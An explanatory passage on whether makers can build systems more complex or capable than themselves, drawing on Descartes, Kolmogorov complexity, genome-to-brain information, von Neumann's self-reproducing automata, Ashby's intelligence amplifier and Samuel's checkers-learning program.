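# Can people build systems more complex than themselves? The argument, and the record of underestimated difficulty in AI

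## The two claims and what "more complex than its maker" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do the things people use their minds for, such as proving a theorem, reading a letter or finding the way across a room. People who doubt that the field can reach its largest goals have long relied on two claims. The maker claim, which is old and general, is that a maker cannot produce anything more complex, or more intelligent, than itself. The difficulty claim is that AI's remaining problems will turn out harder than researchers expect, because its problems have kept doing so over some seventy years of research.

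Neither claim entails the other, though they often appear together as if each supported the other. The maker claim is about possibility, and the difficulty claim is about time and effort. If the maker claim is true, no amount of time or money will produce a machine that surpasses its builders, but they might still reach every lesser goal on schedule or early. If every forecast in the history of AI had been too hopeful, it would follow that AI is hard to forecast, and probably that it is hard to build, but not that a machine better than its makers cannot exist, because a project can overrun by decades and still finish. Refuting the maker claim would not make AI any easier to build, since something possible can still take a thousand years.

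The two claims also call for different evidence. The maker claim is about all makers, so one clear counterexample refutes it. The difficulty claim is based on a record of AI problems that proved harder than expected, and one problem solved earlier than expected weakens it only slightly.

The failures of AI projects alone are weak evidence for a ceiling, since problems that are merely hard would produce the same failures. The hypothesis that the projects fail because of a ceiling is coherent and would link the two claims, but every problem that people solved late, after others had given up on it, counts against it.

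### From Descartes to "up-creation"

The maker claim has a precursor in René Descartes' Third Meditation (1641), which holds that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Descartes reasoned that if a cause gave its effect more reality than it had, the excess would have to come from nothing, which is impossible. A stone, he wrote, cannot begin to exist unless its cause contains, in the same or a higher form, everything that goes into the stone. Lee, in *Descartes' Causal Principles*, separates this general principle from a special one for ideas, which holds that the cause of an idea must have at least as much reality as the thing it represents. Descartes needed the special principle for a proof of God. He had an idea of an infinite being, but he was finite, so he concluded that the idea must have come from outside him.

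Descartes's scale of "reality" has very few levels. A shape or a motion has less reality than the thing whose shape or motion it is, and a finite thing has less than an infinite one. The scale does not rank finite things by number of parts or intelligence, so a stone and a philosopher are on the same level as finite substances. Because reality in this sense is not complexity, the principle does not rule out a clever machine. Descartes also wrote of the *total* cause, so anyone who uses the principle to ask where the contents of an effect came from has to count everything that went in, not only the person who gets the credit. Mathematicians can prove a modern counterpart of that part of the principle.

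The technology writer Kevin Kelly puts the intuition in popular form in *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an essay in The Technium. He asks where the extra intelligence will come from if people are to make intelligences greater than themselves, and writes, "Surely their smartness can't come from our relative dumbness, right?" He traces the intuition to the fact that most made things fall short of their makers. Puppets do not breathe, for example, and statues do not reproduce. But he also gives counterexamples. Schoolchildren use calculators that are thousands of times better at arithmetic than they will ever be. A program that beats the world chess champion must play better than any of its programmers. Evolution, which he calls a very dumb process, produced human minds from single cells.

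After conceding all this, Kelly keeps a narrower doubt, that a mind may have to reach some threshold before it can build its superior. He thinks a frog's mind surely falls below the threshold, a chimpanzee's probably does, and the human mind may too. His evidence is "a long list of expensive AI failures". Here he moves from one claim to the other, because a list of failures is evidence about how hard the work is and can't show where a threshold lies or whether one exists. When Kelly wrote, the only success he could name was Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He discounted even that, because Kasparov had been rattled by a move he took for a human one.

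### How people make AI systems

Three terms from AI recur in both arguments. In **symbolic AI**, people write out the knowledge and rules a program uses. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) dates its dominance from the 1960s to the 1980s and names Marvin Minsky as one of its champions. In **machine learning**, people write a procedure that fits a program to data or experience, and the fitting sets the program's behaviour. The best-known case is the artificial neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. If each of N units connects to every other, training has to set about N² strengths. **Human-level AI** means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can do, rather than just one game or trade.

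The maker claim sounds most natural for symbolic programming, where it seems that whatever is in the program must first have been in somebody's head. In machine learning, much of what ends up in the system comes from data that nobody on the team has read.

### Three senses of "complex"

In 1948 the mathematician John von Neumann remarked in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* that everybody has a vague concept of "complication", that nobody had defined it clearly, and that people still assume they know how it behaves. He then designed on paper a machine that can build machines more complex than itself. "Complication" can mean at least three different things.

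**Structural complexity** means how many parts a system has and how intricately they connect. Von Neumann used this sense when he compared the roughly 10¹⁰ neurons of the human nervous system with the 10³ to 10⁶ parts of the machines of his day.

**Description length**, or Kolmogorov complexity after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object, in a programming language fixed in advance. Mathematicians write it K(x) for an object x and count it in bits. A string of a million zeros has a tiny description length, because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a description length close to a million bits, because it has no pattern and the program has to contain the record itself. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that is the same for every x. No general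 method can find K(x) exactly, but the length of any program that produces x is an upper bound. A program can always contain x in full, so K(x) exceeds the length of x by at most a constant, as *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) sets out.

**Capability** is what a system can do, measured by its performance on tasks, whatever its size or its description length.

A system can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Zador imagines a nervous system whose only rule is that each neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. With a billion neurons it would have an enormous number of connections, but one sentence would describe it, and it would probably do nothing of interest. The coin-flip record has the greatest description length that its size allows, but its structure is a plain line and it has no capability. A pocket calculator has a modest number of parts and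 does long division better than anyone. An extreme case is the Julia set, an endlessly detailed shape that mathematicians draw by repeating a short formula. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) points out that listing one in full would take infinite information, while generating it takes very little.

### The one rigorous limit

For description length there is a theorem, and it is the nearest thing to a proof of the maker claim. If a program p, run on an input x, produces an output y, then

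K(y) ≤ K(p) + K(x) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language and not on p, x or y. Marcus Hutter lists it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* among the basic properties of K, with the gloss that transforming x does not increase its information content.

The proof takes a few lines. Take the shortest program that produces p and the shortest program that produces x. Put them one after the other, and add a short fixed instruction: run both, then run what the first one gave you on what the second one gave you. The whole thing is a program that produces y. Its length is K(p) + K(x) plus the length of the fixed instruction. The shortest program for y cannot be longer than this one, since this one already works. (The computer has to know where one program stops and the next begins, so the standard definition admits only programs that mark their own end.)

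Suppose p has a description length of 10,000 bits and x has one of 1,000,000 bits. The output can then have a description length of about 1,010,000 bits, roughly a hundred times that of p. Even if p merely copies its input, it produces an object with a far greater description length than its own. But the output's description length cannot exceed the sum of those of p and x by more than a constant. A maker with no input therefore cannot produce anything whose description length exceeds its own by more than a constant, and to that extent the maker claim is correct. But all human makers have input. Engineers read, measure, copy, ask colleagues and download things, and everything they take in this way is part of x.

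Random input also counts as part of x. A program that records a billion coin flips produces an output with a description length of about a billion bits, which come from the coins. Randomness is therefore a way around the limit on description length, but it does not help with *knowledge*, meaning the information that x carries about some other thing w. This information is the number of bits that having x saves when you describe w. Peter Grünwald and Paul Vitányi prove in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that processing x with a program f can raise this number by no more than K(f) plus a constant. For example, a program cannot compute the census of Peru from a table of tides unless the program already contains the census. Péter Gács's *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) show that adding randomness, as a program would by guessing, increases the information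 about w only with negligible probability.

A defender of the maker claim could argue that intelligence requires knowledge and knowledge requires bits, so a limit on bits also limits intelligence. This is partly right, since a machine that answers ten million unrelated factual questions has to hold the answers in some form. But the theorem doesn't restrict where those bits come from, and they often enter the machine from the world without passing through the builder's head.

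Skills, unlike facts, may take surprisingly few bits to describe. Zador gives the example of a one-line rule: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. Carrying out that instruction takes a huge amount of computing, but this doesn't affect K, which measures the length of the shortest program, not how long it runs. That line and the rules of Go together make a very short description of a player that beats whoever wrote the line. The inequality limits only description length, so it can hold even when a system outplays its maker.

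### The genome and the brain

Biology offers a worked case in which a small object gives rise to a much larger one.

*The complete sequence of a human genome*, by the Telomere-to-Telomere Consortium, reports a length of 3.055 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, which takes 2 bits to record, so the sequence takes 6.1 billion bits, or about 0.76 gigabytes. A person inherits two nearly identical copies, and counting both in full brings the total to only 1.5 gigabytes. Zador compares a gigabyte to about an hour of streaming video.

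The most direct way to describe the brain's wiring is to list, for every synapse (a junction through which one neuron signals to another), the neuron that receives the signal. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 36.3 bits. For 10¹⁴ synapses, the list is 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits long, or roughly 450 terabytes.

The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four male brains. A later study of five women's brains by the same technique gave an average of 67 billion, and Goriely puts the defensible range at 61 to 99 billion. This hardly affects the storage estimate, because the number of bits needed to identify a neuron only rises from 35.8 to 36.5 across that range. The number of synapses matters much more. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, takes the figure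 of 10¹⁴ from a standard neuroscience textbook, where it amounts to about a thousand synapses per neuron, but he found other sources that give ten or thirty times as many. His own storage estimate for 86 billion neurons, which includes recording which terminal of each neuron takes part, is 390 to 600 terabytes at a thousand synapses per neuron and ten times that at ten thousand, so hundreds of terabytes is the low end.

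By Zador's round numbers, the list is about 600,000 times larger than the genome. He describes the gap as at least six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) repeats that figure. The ratio would pass a million at about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ synapses, which is well within the range of estimates, so the difference doesn't affect the argument.

A genome of this size cannot contain the list, though a small enough animal's could. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the same arithmetic gives a list of about 7 kilobytes. Zador argues that a mammal's genome must instead hold rules for wiring up a brain during development. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes those rules as a programme by which the brain grows, is refined by its neurons' own activity, and changes through experience. Von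 Neumann guessed something similar in 1948, five years before the discovery of DNA's structure, when he wrote that a gene probably contains only "general pointers, general cues".

But 450 terabytes is the length of one description of the brain, so it is only an upper bound on the length of the shortest. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) shows how much a better code can shrink a description. A table with a yes or no for every possible pair of neurons takes about 10²² bits, while a list of each neuron's actual neighbours describes the same wiring in 1.3 × 10¹⁶. Regularity in the wiring shortens the description further. The human brain's connections are mostly local, and *From Caenorhabditis elegans to the Human Connectome* (2014), which estimated the description length of wiring diagrams by running a compression program on them, found that such networks take less to describe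 than networks with many long-range connections.

The genome is far smaller than a list of the brain's connections, and neuroscientists have drawn opposite conclusions from this gap about the length of the brain's shortest description. In *Comments and General Discussion*, a published exchange about mapping the brain's wiring, one group applied the theorem that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that define its construction. Since the genome is about a gigabyte, they concluded that the brain's actual complexity must be many orders of magnitude smaller than the list of its connections. *Lost in translation* argues that because the genome cannot specify the brain's architecture, much of that architecture must differ from one person to the next.

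The two positions are consistent if x includes every input. Besides its genome, an embryo gets an egg cell that can read the genome, surroundings, years of experience, and a great deal of chance. According to *The Genetics of Brain Wiring*, small numbers of molecules steer a growing nerve fibre, so random fluctuations disturb its course. Backup pathways in development absorb much of this noise, but not all of it. *What makes each of us unique?* describes an experiment on genetically identical fruit flies. The number of neurons in one visual cell group ranged from 22 to 68, and chance determined which of two target areas each neuron settled on. The resulting left-right asymmetry predicted how well a fly stayed oriented towards an object. The trait was stable throughout the fly's life, and its offspring did not inherit it.

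The length of the description therefore depends on which object is being described. The plan that all human brains share cannot take much longer to describe than the genome, the egg cell and the surroundings common to everyone. The exact wiring of one adult brain may take vastly longer, though nobody knows how much, because it includes the traces of that person's accidents and experience.

Researchers can use artificial networks to test whether a brief set of rules can produce a large network that works. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Models in this line of work use a small "genomic" network to generate the connections of a larger one. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) compared networks built this way with networks trained directly, on two test tasks. The generated networks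 performed equally well, and their connections were far more compressible. The tasks were small and the results may not apply to brains, but they show that a brief specification doesn't have to reduce performance.

The brain is plainly more complex in structure than the genome it grew from, with 10¹⁴ connections against a chain of 3 × 10⁹ letters. It is also more capable, since a genome in a test tube does nothing. In description length, the plan that all brains share exceeds the genome by no more than what the egg and the surroundings add. An individual brain probably exceeds the genome by a lot, and the difference comes from outside.

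Anyone who makes the maker claim about machines must also choose what "complex" means. If it means structure, the growth of any brain refutes the claim. If it means description length, a version of the claim is true, but the maker's total then includes every library, instrument and data set that the builders can reach, so the limit is very high. Kelly's question about smartness and dumbness was about capability, and the theorem does not apply to capability.

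## Von Neumann's argument that machines can only make simpler machines

Von Neumann asked an earlier and more exact version of Kelly's question about where the extra intelligence would come from. In a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, he asked it about machines in general and explained why a limit on what they can build looks unavoidable.

A machine that can build another must in some way contain a complete description of the product, as well as equipment that reads the description and carries out the work. Since the builder contains both, the product should be less complicated than the builder, and anything the product builds should be simpler still. Von Neumann called this a "degenerating tendency". Ordinary engineering seems to support the argument, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts people make with it. The argument is stronger than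 the maker claim because it rules out products as complicated as the builder, as well as more complicated ones.

Von Neumann granted that the reasoning was somewhat plausible but pointed out that it contradicts the most obvious facts of nature. Organisms produce offspring as complex as themselves, and complexity has increased over long periods of evolution.

Reproduction alone could be reconciled with the argument if a gene holds only cues and the parent's body supplies the rest. Von Neumann considered this possibility in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949 (published only in 1966). Evolution can't be explained this way, because it began with simple things in lifeless surroundings, where nothing complex was available to supply what the description left out.

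So the argument has a faulty step, but in 1948 nobody understood organisms well enough to find it by studying them. Von Neumann looked for it in machines he described on paper, where he knew every part.

### One fixed machine, any instruction

His model was the universal machine that the logician Alan Turing had described about twelve years earlier. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a paper tape divided into squares, each either blank or dotted. At each step the machine inspects one square. Its state and the contents of that square determine which state it enters next, whether the tape moves, and whether it leaves a dot. A table of these outcomes, with ten rows for a machine with five states, describes the machine completely.

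A table is only text, so somebody can write it on a tape. Turing designed one fixed machine that reads any such table and then does whatever the machine in the table would do. This universal machine can match every other machine, including ones twice its size, without growing, because a bigger machine just has a longer table on the tape. This seems impossible at first, for much the same reason that building an equal does, but von Neumann thought it no more mysterious than the ability to use a dictionary and a grammar.

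Turing's machines only write marks, but von Neumann needed machines that build machines. He imagined a reservoir in which many loose parts float, of perhaps a dozen kinds. In a sketch for friends earlier that year he had listed rigid girders, a "muscle" that contracts, organs that weld and cut, and several elements that handle signals. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, quotes his 1949 warning that if the parts are too capable "you lose the problem at the moment of defining it". If they are too small, the designer gets stuck in physics and chemistry.

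The design has three components.

- A, the constructor, takes an instruction, which is a chain of parts that encodes a description, and builds the machine it describes.
- B, the copier, takes an instruction and makes a second one exactly like it.
- C, the control, has A build the machine and B copy the instruction, then places the copy inside the new machine and releases it.

Von Neumann called the three together D. Given the instruction for a loom, D builds a loom. An instruction can also describe D itself. Von Neumann called this instruction I_D and used the name E for D with I_D inside it. When E runs, A reads I_D and builds a second D, B copies I_D, and C puts the copy into the second D, making it another E.

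This construction avoids an infinite regress, in which a machine that contains a full description of itself would seem to need a description of that description, and so on. I_D describes only D, a machine with an empty slot for an instruction. D is complete before anybody writes I_D, and its three components work on any instruction. The only part of E that I_D leaves out is I_D itself, which the copier can add without a description because it copies the original directly. *From Idea to Reality* explains that the regress is blocked because the machine uses the tape twice, first reading it as orders and then copying it without interpreting it.

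A builder needs only a description of one part of its product and the ability to copy the rest, so the argument is wrong to assume that it needs a complete description. Sayama and Nehaniv (2024), in *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, find a second solution in von Neumann's work, in which a machine examines its own body and builds a duplicate as it goes, without a separate description. They also note that living cells use the first method, copying DNA without interpreting it and carrying out its code to make proteins.

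### A by-product that grows

E only builds copies of itself. To make a machine that also builds something else, von Neumann replaced I_D with a longer instruction that describes both D and another machine, F. He called the resulting machine, D with this instruction inside it, E_F. Each time it runs, E_F builds another E_F and an F.

For example, suppose D has 1,000 parts, F starts with 500, and the instruction uses one tape element for each part it describes. Over many generations, mutations lengthen the section of the instruction that describes F until it specifies 3,000 parts.

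| | Before the mutations | After the mutations |
|---|---|---|
| D (constructor, copier, control) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Instruction describing D and F | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| E_F in total | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| By-product F | 500 | 3,000 |

D is unchanged, but this 1,000-part builder now produces something three times its own size, with more parts than the whole E_F that began the line. The physicist Freeman Dyson, whom *From Idea to Reality* quotes, applied this to biology in 1979, arguing that evolution can leave the basic biochemical machinery alone and extend the genetic instructions.

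A line's survival depends on where a mutation falls. After a mutation in the F section of the instruction, the machine builds a changed by-product, F′, and copies the changed instruction into its offspring, which also build F′. A mutation in the section that describes D usually gives the next generation a defective constructor, copier or control, and the line ends. In the example, 1,000 of the 1,500 elements describe D before the mutations, so two-thirds of random changes fall in that section, compared with a quarter afterwards.

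One tape element per part is a low estimate, since von Neumann expected an instruction to be larger than the thing it describes. With ten elements per part, E_F would grow from 16,000 to 41,000 while F still grew from 500 to 3,000. In both versions F is smaller than the E_F that builds it, so a defender of the old argument could say it still holds for each act of construction.

The version von Neumann gave in Illinois removes that defence as well. There the control leaves F attached to the offspring. The parent consists of D and the instruction, 2,500 parts in all, and its offspring consists of D, F and the instruction, 3,000 parts in all. The offspring therefore has more parts than its parent without any mutation. This gain happens only once, because the parent carried a plan for F but did not contain F itself, and the next generation also has 3,000 parts. The offspring's description is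 barely longer than the parent's, since F follows from the instruction.

### Where a longer instruction comes from

Any further growth has to be in the instruction, which in the example means adding 2,500 elements. Von Neumann acknowledged to the Hixon audience that a larger product needs a larger instruction, so something of matching size and complexity has to enter the process. In Illinois he stressed that neither the constructor nor the copier by itself breaks the old principle that machines can only make simpler machines.

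Copying errors can easily add length without adding complication in von Neumann's sense. He said in 1949 that by complication he meant how involved a thing's purposive operations are, which is much closer to capability than to a count of parts. A copier with a fault that repeats the last element each time would add the 2,500 elements in 2,500 generations, but the result would be the old F with a long tail of identical parts. Random insertions would give a long F that most likely does nothing. These examples use errors that repeat or insert elements because the kind of mutation von Neumann defined changes one element and never lengthens the tape.

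Getting useful additions requires selection. If machines compete for loose parts, those whose F helps them get parts will leave more copies, and their instructions will spread. As the variants that do worse fail, the surviving instructions come to contain information from the surroundings about how to gather parts. An engineer could also write the new section directly. In both cases, the new information comes from outside the machine, as the theorem on description length requires.

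Von Neumann's own design includes no such filter. Sayama and Nehaniv divide his problem into two questions: how a machine can produce something at least as complex as itself, and how complexity can rise over many generations. They credit him with explicit solutions to the first. He answered the second only in principle, without implementing it, and they observe that his worked example contains no source of variation, so it produces no errors for a filter to act on. Working systems came in the 1990s with T. S. Ray's Tierra and Sayama's evoloops, which are self-reproducing patterns on a grid. The grid's rules are deterministic, but the patterns still vary, compete and evolve.

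An earlier experiment suggests that variation and inheritance are not enough to make complexity grow. *From Idea to Reality* describes how Nils Aall Barricelli came to Princeton in 1953 to use the computer that von Neumann's group had built. In his earlier hand-drawn trials, whole numbers occupied a strip of squares. A number n copied itself n squares to the right, or to the left if it was negative, and when two numbers tried to enter the same square, a different number appeared there as a mutation. The population adapted and stabilised. Barricelli was dissatisfied because the numbers could never become anything but numbers, however many mutations occurred. His setup had no equivalent of an instruction that can describe a larger thing. He then changed the rules so that each number could reproduce only with a neighbour's help, and cooperating groups appeared. In 1960 he had such groups compete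 at a simple board game. Play improved somewhat in several runs, but the results were inconsistent, and in one run a parasite stopped its host from improving further.

### The minimum level

Von Neumann ended his lecture with the more general claim that machines below a certain minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can reproduce themselves or even construct "higher entities". In Illinois he measured this level by the crudest standard available, the number of parts. He guessed that a machine made from one or two dozen kinds of simple part would need millions of parts to reach the minimum, and he expected somebody to work out a better estimate before long.

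He had not proved any of this. E shows that at least one machine escapes degeneration, so for a given set of parts the minimum can't be larger than E, but this doesn't show that everything smaller degenerates. A count of parts can't mark the boundary either, since a heap of ten million girders builds nothing, and von Neumann himself added that the parts must be properly arranged. Some very simple things, such as growing crystals, also make more of themselves. He excluded crystals by reserving the word "self-reproduction" for things that can also pass on mutations. The minimum therefore depends on which parts are available and on what counts as reproduction.

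Before he died in 1957, he worked out one detailed design, for a flat grid of cells that each take one of a small number of states. *From Idea to Reality* gives its size as about 200,000 cells for one machine and its tape. This was so far beyond the computers of the time that the first implementation, somewhat simplified, did not appear until 1995. The cell count neither confirms nor refutes his guess of millions, because cells on a grid are a different kind of part from girders in a reservoir.

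Menezes and Kabamba (2008), in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, note that nobody published a value for the threshold in the sixty years after von Neumann proposed it. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) later published a formal theorem in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*. They rank machines by how many generations of machines they can start. Suppose a workshop has a press that can make a lathe, a lathe that can make a drill, and a drill that can't make any machine. The drill has rank 0, the lathe 1 and the press 2, so each machine has a lower rank than the one that made it. If the workshop also has a machine that can copy itself, that machine can start an endless series of generations. It has rank 3, which is the threshold for this workshop. The theorem states that a machine can make another machine without a fall in rank if and only if it meets the threshold.

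This proves something narrower than von Neumann's claim. Meeting the threshold guarantees that a line of machines can continue, but the definition of rank doesn't address whether later machines are more complex than earlier ones. Kabamba and colleagues use the rank to derive the least information needed to specify a machine that meets the threshold, and the shortest description of such a machine in a given language. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) applies von Neumann's threshold to language models that improve themselves, and similarly proposes defining it as the minimum description length of a self-reproducing automaton. This makes the threshold a definite number for each language, although any working design gives only an upper bound on it.

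The simulation in the 2011 paper also points to a cause of degeneration that has little to do with complexity. A robot arm assembles another arm from components but places them slightly inaccurately. These errors can grow over generations until an arm can no longer place parts accurately enough to reproduce. When the arms sense and correct their errors, reproduction succeeds.

### Reproduction or growth

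Many later researchers took self-reproduction to be von Neumann's main problem. In a 2011 talk, *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, McMullin argues that this misses von Neumann's purpose, and describes repeated failures to define "non-trivial" self-reproduction. Arthur Burks, who edited von Neumann's unfinished work, pointed out that a single cell "reproduces" on a grid where any cell switches on when a neighbour is on. He therefore required a self-reproducing machine to be a Turing machine as well. In 1973 Gabor Herman met that requirement with a system that spreads like a crystal and merely has a universal computer attached. In 1984 Christopher Langton instead required that a description be copied and decoded separately, but his own small looping pattern met this requirement and still looked trivial to McMullin.

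On McMullin's reading, von Neumann's real problem was how machines can construct more complex machines in a general and open-ended way. A solution would be a class of machines, from simple to very complex, all able to reproduce themselves and all connected by mutations. The machines E_F form such a class, with one for every F that the parts allow. They all share D, and changes to the F section of the instruction lead from one to another. Reproduction matters because natural selection requires it, though McMullin adds that it is not sufficient.

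The order of von Neumann's questions supports this reading. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), which follows McMullin, quotes him asking whether automata can build automata exactly like themselves, and then whether such construction can "progress from simpler types to increasingly complicated types". The paper treats the first question as preparation for the second. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, likewise describes his design as a scheme for evolving machines. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he also wanted automata complex enough to solve difficult scientific and engineering problems, and saw reproduction and evolution as ways to produce them.

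If McMullin is right, von Neumann showed that a path leads from simple machines to complex ones, and that no machine along it has to contain a complete description of its successor. For structural complexity, his construction is a second counterexample to the maker claim, along with the brain that grows from a genome. He did not show that any real population would follow the path. The design has no energy supply and no way to repair itself, and it does not explain how the first such machine could arise. The construction also puts no limit on what F can do, because D will build anything that can be described in an instruction and made from the available parts. The hard part is getting the instruction, and the construction gives no estimate of how long that takes.

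## Whether a machine can outperform the person who designed it

Von Neumann's constructor builds whatever its instruction describes, but if a person writes the instruction, the machine's skill may seem to be only a copy of the writer's. Ada Lovelace made the classic statement of this doubt in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the Engine had no pretensions to originate anything, but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

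Alan Turing replied to Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He granted that she had seen no evidence of machines that did more. But the Analytical Engine was universal in his sense, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any later digital computer, including one that learns. He added that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out what they would do carelessly or not at all. A critic could answer that his surprise came from his own carelessness rather than from anything new in the machines. His more useful point is that people tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, which makes Lovelace's remark sound conclusive. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether White can force a win, yet nobody knows the answer. Similarly, a programmer can know every instruction in a program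 without knowing what the instructions will lead to.

Turing also proposed writing a program for a child's mind, which would be simpler than an adult's, and educating it with rewards and punishments. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected the teacher to know very little about what went on inside the pupil. Lovelace's remark still holds literally for such a machine, since people wrote the learning procedure, but they don't have to know how to do what the machine learns to do.

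### Outplaying and out-calculating

A chess machine could beat its designer simply by examining more moves. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) acknowledged that a machine might well defeat the designer of its program, though the designer could easily weaken its play. In a 1952 article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), asked the harder question of whether a machine could arrive at a deeper strategy than the one its designer gave it.

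According to the editor's introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a group of Ashby's reprinted papers, the question is whether a machine can show more "design" than its designer put in. One famous argument for the existence of God rests on the premise, treated as self-evident, that a machine can't. Ashby answered that it can, if it has a source of variation outside the designer and a way of selecting among the variants.

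Suppose a weak player builds a machine that alters its own strategy at random, using electrical noise. It plays many games with each version and keeps the versions that win more often. The designer supplies only the procedure and the definition of winning, so after enough rounds the strategy may contain ideas that the designer never had and would not understand. By contrast, a programmer who lists all the good moves himself gets a machine that can be no better than he is, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* points out.

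The introduction concludes that the true designer of such a machine is its explicit designer together with the environment that sends it information. Even Descartes' principle allows this, because it applies to a thing's total cause.

### Choosing a selector

Ashby turned this into a general method in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956). He argued that producing answers is easy, because a long enough random sequence contains all of them. He took an equation of 13 symbols, which needs 73 binary digits in a suitable code, and counted each left or right turn of a colliding air molecule as one digit. By his calculation, the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air emit that equation more than 100,000 times a second. They also emit every false equation of the same length, so the output is useless. In Ashby's view, a mathematician's skill lies in rejecting the false ones. He therefore treated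 intelligence as a power of selection and measured it in bits, with a choice from N things counting as log₂ N bits.

Ashby then considered the objection that a device can select only what its designer made it to select, and so can do no more than the designer can. He replied with everyday examples of people who choose a selector and leave the selecting to it. A gardener chooses a sieve, and the sieve removes the stones. A man who knows only two plumbers, Brown and Green, decides to telephone Green, which is a 1-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among the 50,000 in the directory, which is a 15.6-bit selection. The 1-bit choice has determined the 15.6-bit one, which Ashby called amplification.

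To do the same by machine, Ashby coupled the system to be improved to a device that disturbs it at random and stops only when it meets a stated condition. The pair can settle only in a state that meets the condition, although the designer never specified that state. Ashby had built a small example called the Homeostat, made of four interconnected boxes, each with a needle. If the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine changed its internal conditions until they were, drawing on about 300,000 combinations from a table of random numbers. Ashby's answer to the possible objection that the designer had supplied the table, and hence the variation, was to use a noisy vacuum tube instead.

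This argument shows that a solution can turn up, but the search might take far too long. Ashby considered a problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible settings. If only complete combinations can be tested, there are 100¹⁰⁰⁰ to go through. If each component can be tested separately, 100,000 tests are enough, and at one a second they take a little over a day. A machine of this kind therefore needs some way to detect partial success. Ashby thought that social and economic problems, which he most wanted to solve, could probably be split usefully into parts, but he admitted that nobody had explored the question adequately.

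### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers (draughts). *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better than the person who wrote its program.

The program looked at least three moves ahead, and further when captures were pending. It gave each position it reached a score, then worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for it. The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

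score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f is a number that measures some feature, such as how freely the pieces can move, and each w is that feature's weight. Samuel listed 38 features. The program chose which 16 to use at any time and set their weights, including whether each feature counted for or against a position.

To improve the weights, Samuel's program checked its scores against ones based on looking ahead, which are more trustworthy than scores computed directly from the board. After each move, it compared the score it had saved for the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, and the features that had counted in the program's favour gained weight. When a feature repeatedly proved the least informative, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with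 the next one on the list.

In self-play the program acted as two players. During each game, Alpha changed its weights while Beta kept its own fixed. If Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case Alpha was stuck with a system that small changes could not improve.

In a first series of 28 test games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Samuel described its play in the first seven as extremely poor. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during games 15 to 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it approached the level of "a better-than-average player". The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features had the largest weight at some point. In a second series, after Samuel revised the procedure, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6, but after 28 games it still had not learned how to win with two kings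 against one in a double corner.

The reputation of Samuel's checkers program soon outgrew its strength. In 1962 it won a publicised game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's *Research News* called one of the nation's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an analysis of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program, Chinook, became far stronger. Schaeffer found that Nealey's tournament record did not support IBM's claim. The game was a draw until Nealey gave away a king for nothing, and Samuel's program later blundered in a way that would have let him draw. Nealey won the six-game rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship and lost all eight. In his second paper on the program, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported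 greatly improved play but conceded that the program still could not outplay masters.

These defeats matter little to the maker claim, which compares a machine with its maker, not with the world champion. But Samuel contributed much more than the rules. He wrote the features himself and said he had found no satisfactory way for the program to generate its own.

### "Nothing comes out which has not been put in"

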